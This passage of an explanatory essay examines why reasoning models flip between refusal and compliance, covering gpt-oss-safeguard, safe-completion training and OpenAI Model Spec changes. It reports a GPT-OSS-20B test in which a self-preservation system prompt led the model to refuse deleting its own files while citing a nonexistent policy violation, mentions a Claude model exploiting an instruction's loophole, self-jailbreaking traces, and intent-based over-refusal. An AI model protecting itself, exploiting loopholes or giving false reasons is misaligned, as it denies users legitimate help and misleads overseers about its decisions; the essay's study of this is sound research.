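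Ambiguity doesn't always lead to wavering. In an example from *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists two interpretations of an instruction and chooses the one that better serves its goal in a game. A model that treated an unclear safety rule this way could go from a concern to an excuse in one step, as most of the published self-jailbreaking traces do.

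The best available tools for a direct test are two models that OpenAI derived from GPT-OSS. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these models read a developer's policy, reason about whether a piece of content violates it, and give a verdict. OpenAI reports that they apply several policies at once more accurately than the original GPT-OSS models. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from the policy, so giving a model the rule doesn't guarantee that it will apply the rule well.

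OpenAI measured accuracy but not how often the verdict flips within a trace. Anyone can download the models, so a researcher could have them judge the same content under a vague policy, a precise one and a contradictory one, and count the flips. The result might not fully apply to refusals, because judging someone else's text differs from deciding whether to answer a user.

### Citing a policy without applying it

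Frequent mentions of a policy in a trace don't prove that the model is struggling with that policy. In one test, GPT-OSS-20B received a system prompt telling it to care only about self-preservation. The user then asked how to delete the model's local files. Before refusing, the model wrote in its trace that this would facilitate wrongdoing, cited a policy against such help, and repeated the point several times, but it never mentioned the system prompt.

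Without that system prompt, the same model considered its policy, wrote that the request was allowed, and gave instructions. Deleting files from one's own computer is obviously not wrongdoing, and the policy was the same in both runs. The instruction about self-preservation apparently changed the outcome, though the reason written in the trace was different.

The test has only one trace per condition, and it doesn't establish that the model was hiding anything. A model trained to refuse on policy grounds may cite policy in its refusals, whatever prompted them. The trace also contains no flip, since the model leans only toward refusing. Still, it is a reason for caution about treating flips as attempts to interpret the policy. If a model can cite a violation that doesn't exist, it can also alternate between "the policy forbids this" and "the policy allows this" for reasons unrelated to the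 policy's wording.

### Limiting the output

OpenAI has responded to unclear cases partly by changing the decision the model has to make. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, start from the problem that refusal training depends heavily on how a user's intent sounds. They gave o3 two prompts asking for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model answered the neutral prompt in full and refused the more suspicious one.

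Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, builds on deliberative alignment but replaces the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer then earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the guidance. (These scores are invented.)

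In a controlled comparison, a model given the new training was safer than a refusal-trained model on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on others. Human reviewers judged its answers more helpful than the refusal-trained model's in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on these dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many ways besides this training.

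This method could plausibly reduce flips, because a model that would withhold dangerous details from both a student and a criminal has little reason to go back and forth over which of them it is talking to. But the method also makes one of the rules less precise. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the decision depended mostly on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. Under the new one, it depends on whether the answer would meaningfully help someone do harm, which is a matter of degree. A model could therefore waver over how much to say instead of whether to help.

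Yuan and colleagues measured the safety, helpfulness and severity of final answers, not flips in traces. The two reward models also score only the final answer, so training does not directly discourage flips in the trace.

The flips would also be hard to count. In the printed GPT-5 trace, the model notes the danger, plans a safe alternative, writes that it must refuse to give details, and then plans to offer general references. A labeller who had to mark each step as either refusal or compliance could count up to three flips, even though the model plans throughout to withhold the details and help in general terms. A fair comparison with older models would need a separate label for partial help.

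### A Model Spec built on values

OpenAI's other response is to give models more of the reasoning behind the rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) defended explicit rules because they reduce variation across similar prompts, and argued that "the cost of ambiguity increases" as models become more capable. The Spec handles conflicts through a chain of command, which ranks instructions by authority. This helps only if the model can tell that a higher-ranking rule applies. In the conflict over good intentions that Zhang and colleagues describe, part of the problem was that the Spec's safety section didn't list the risk in question.

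The October 2026 version rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

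The ambiguity hypothesis doesn't clearly predict the effect of this change. A model that knows a rule's purpose may be able to settle a case that the wording leaves open, which should reduce flips. But broad values can also supply arguments for both sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

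The new Spec may change little in practice, since Mowshowitz considers it similar to the old one overall, with the same red lines and essentially the same chain of command. Any effect on flips would therefore probably be larger for borderline requests than for plainly harmful ones, which firm limits still cover.

OpenAI hasn't reported whether the new Spec changes how often models flip. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company is still exploring ways to train models on the values and will share results later. The article also reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the document, so comparing models released before and after October would be a poor test. It would be better to train two copies of the same model, one on each version of the Spec, and count flips on the same borderline prompts.
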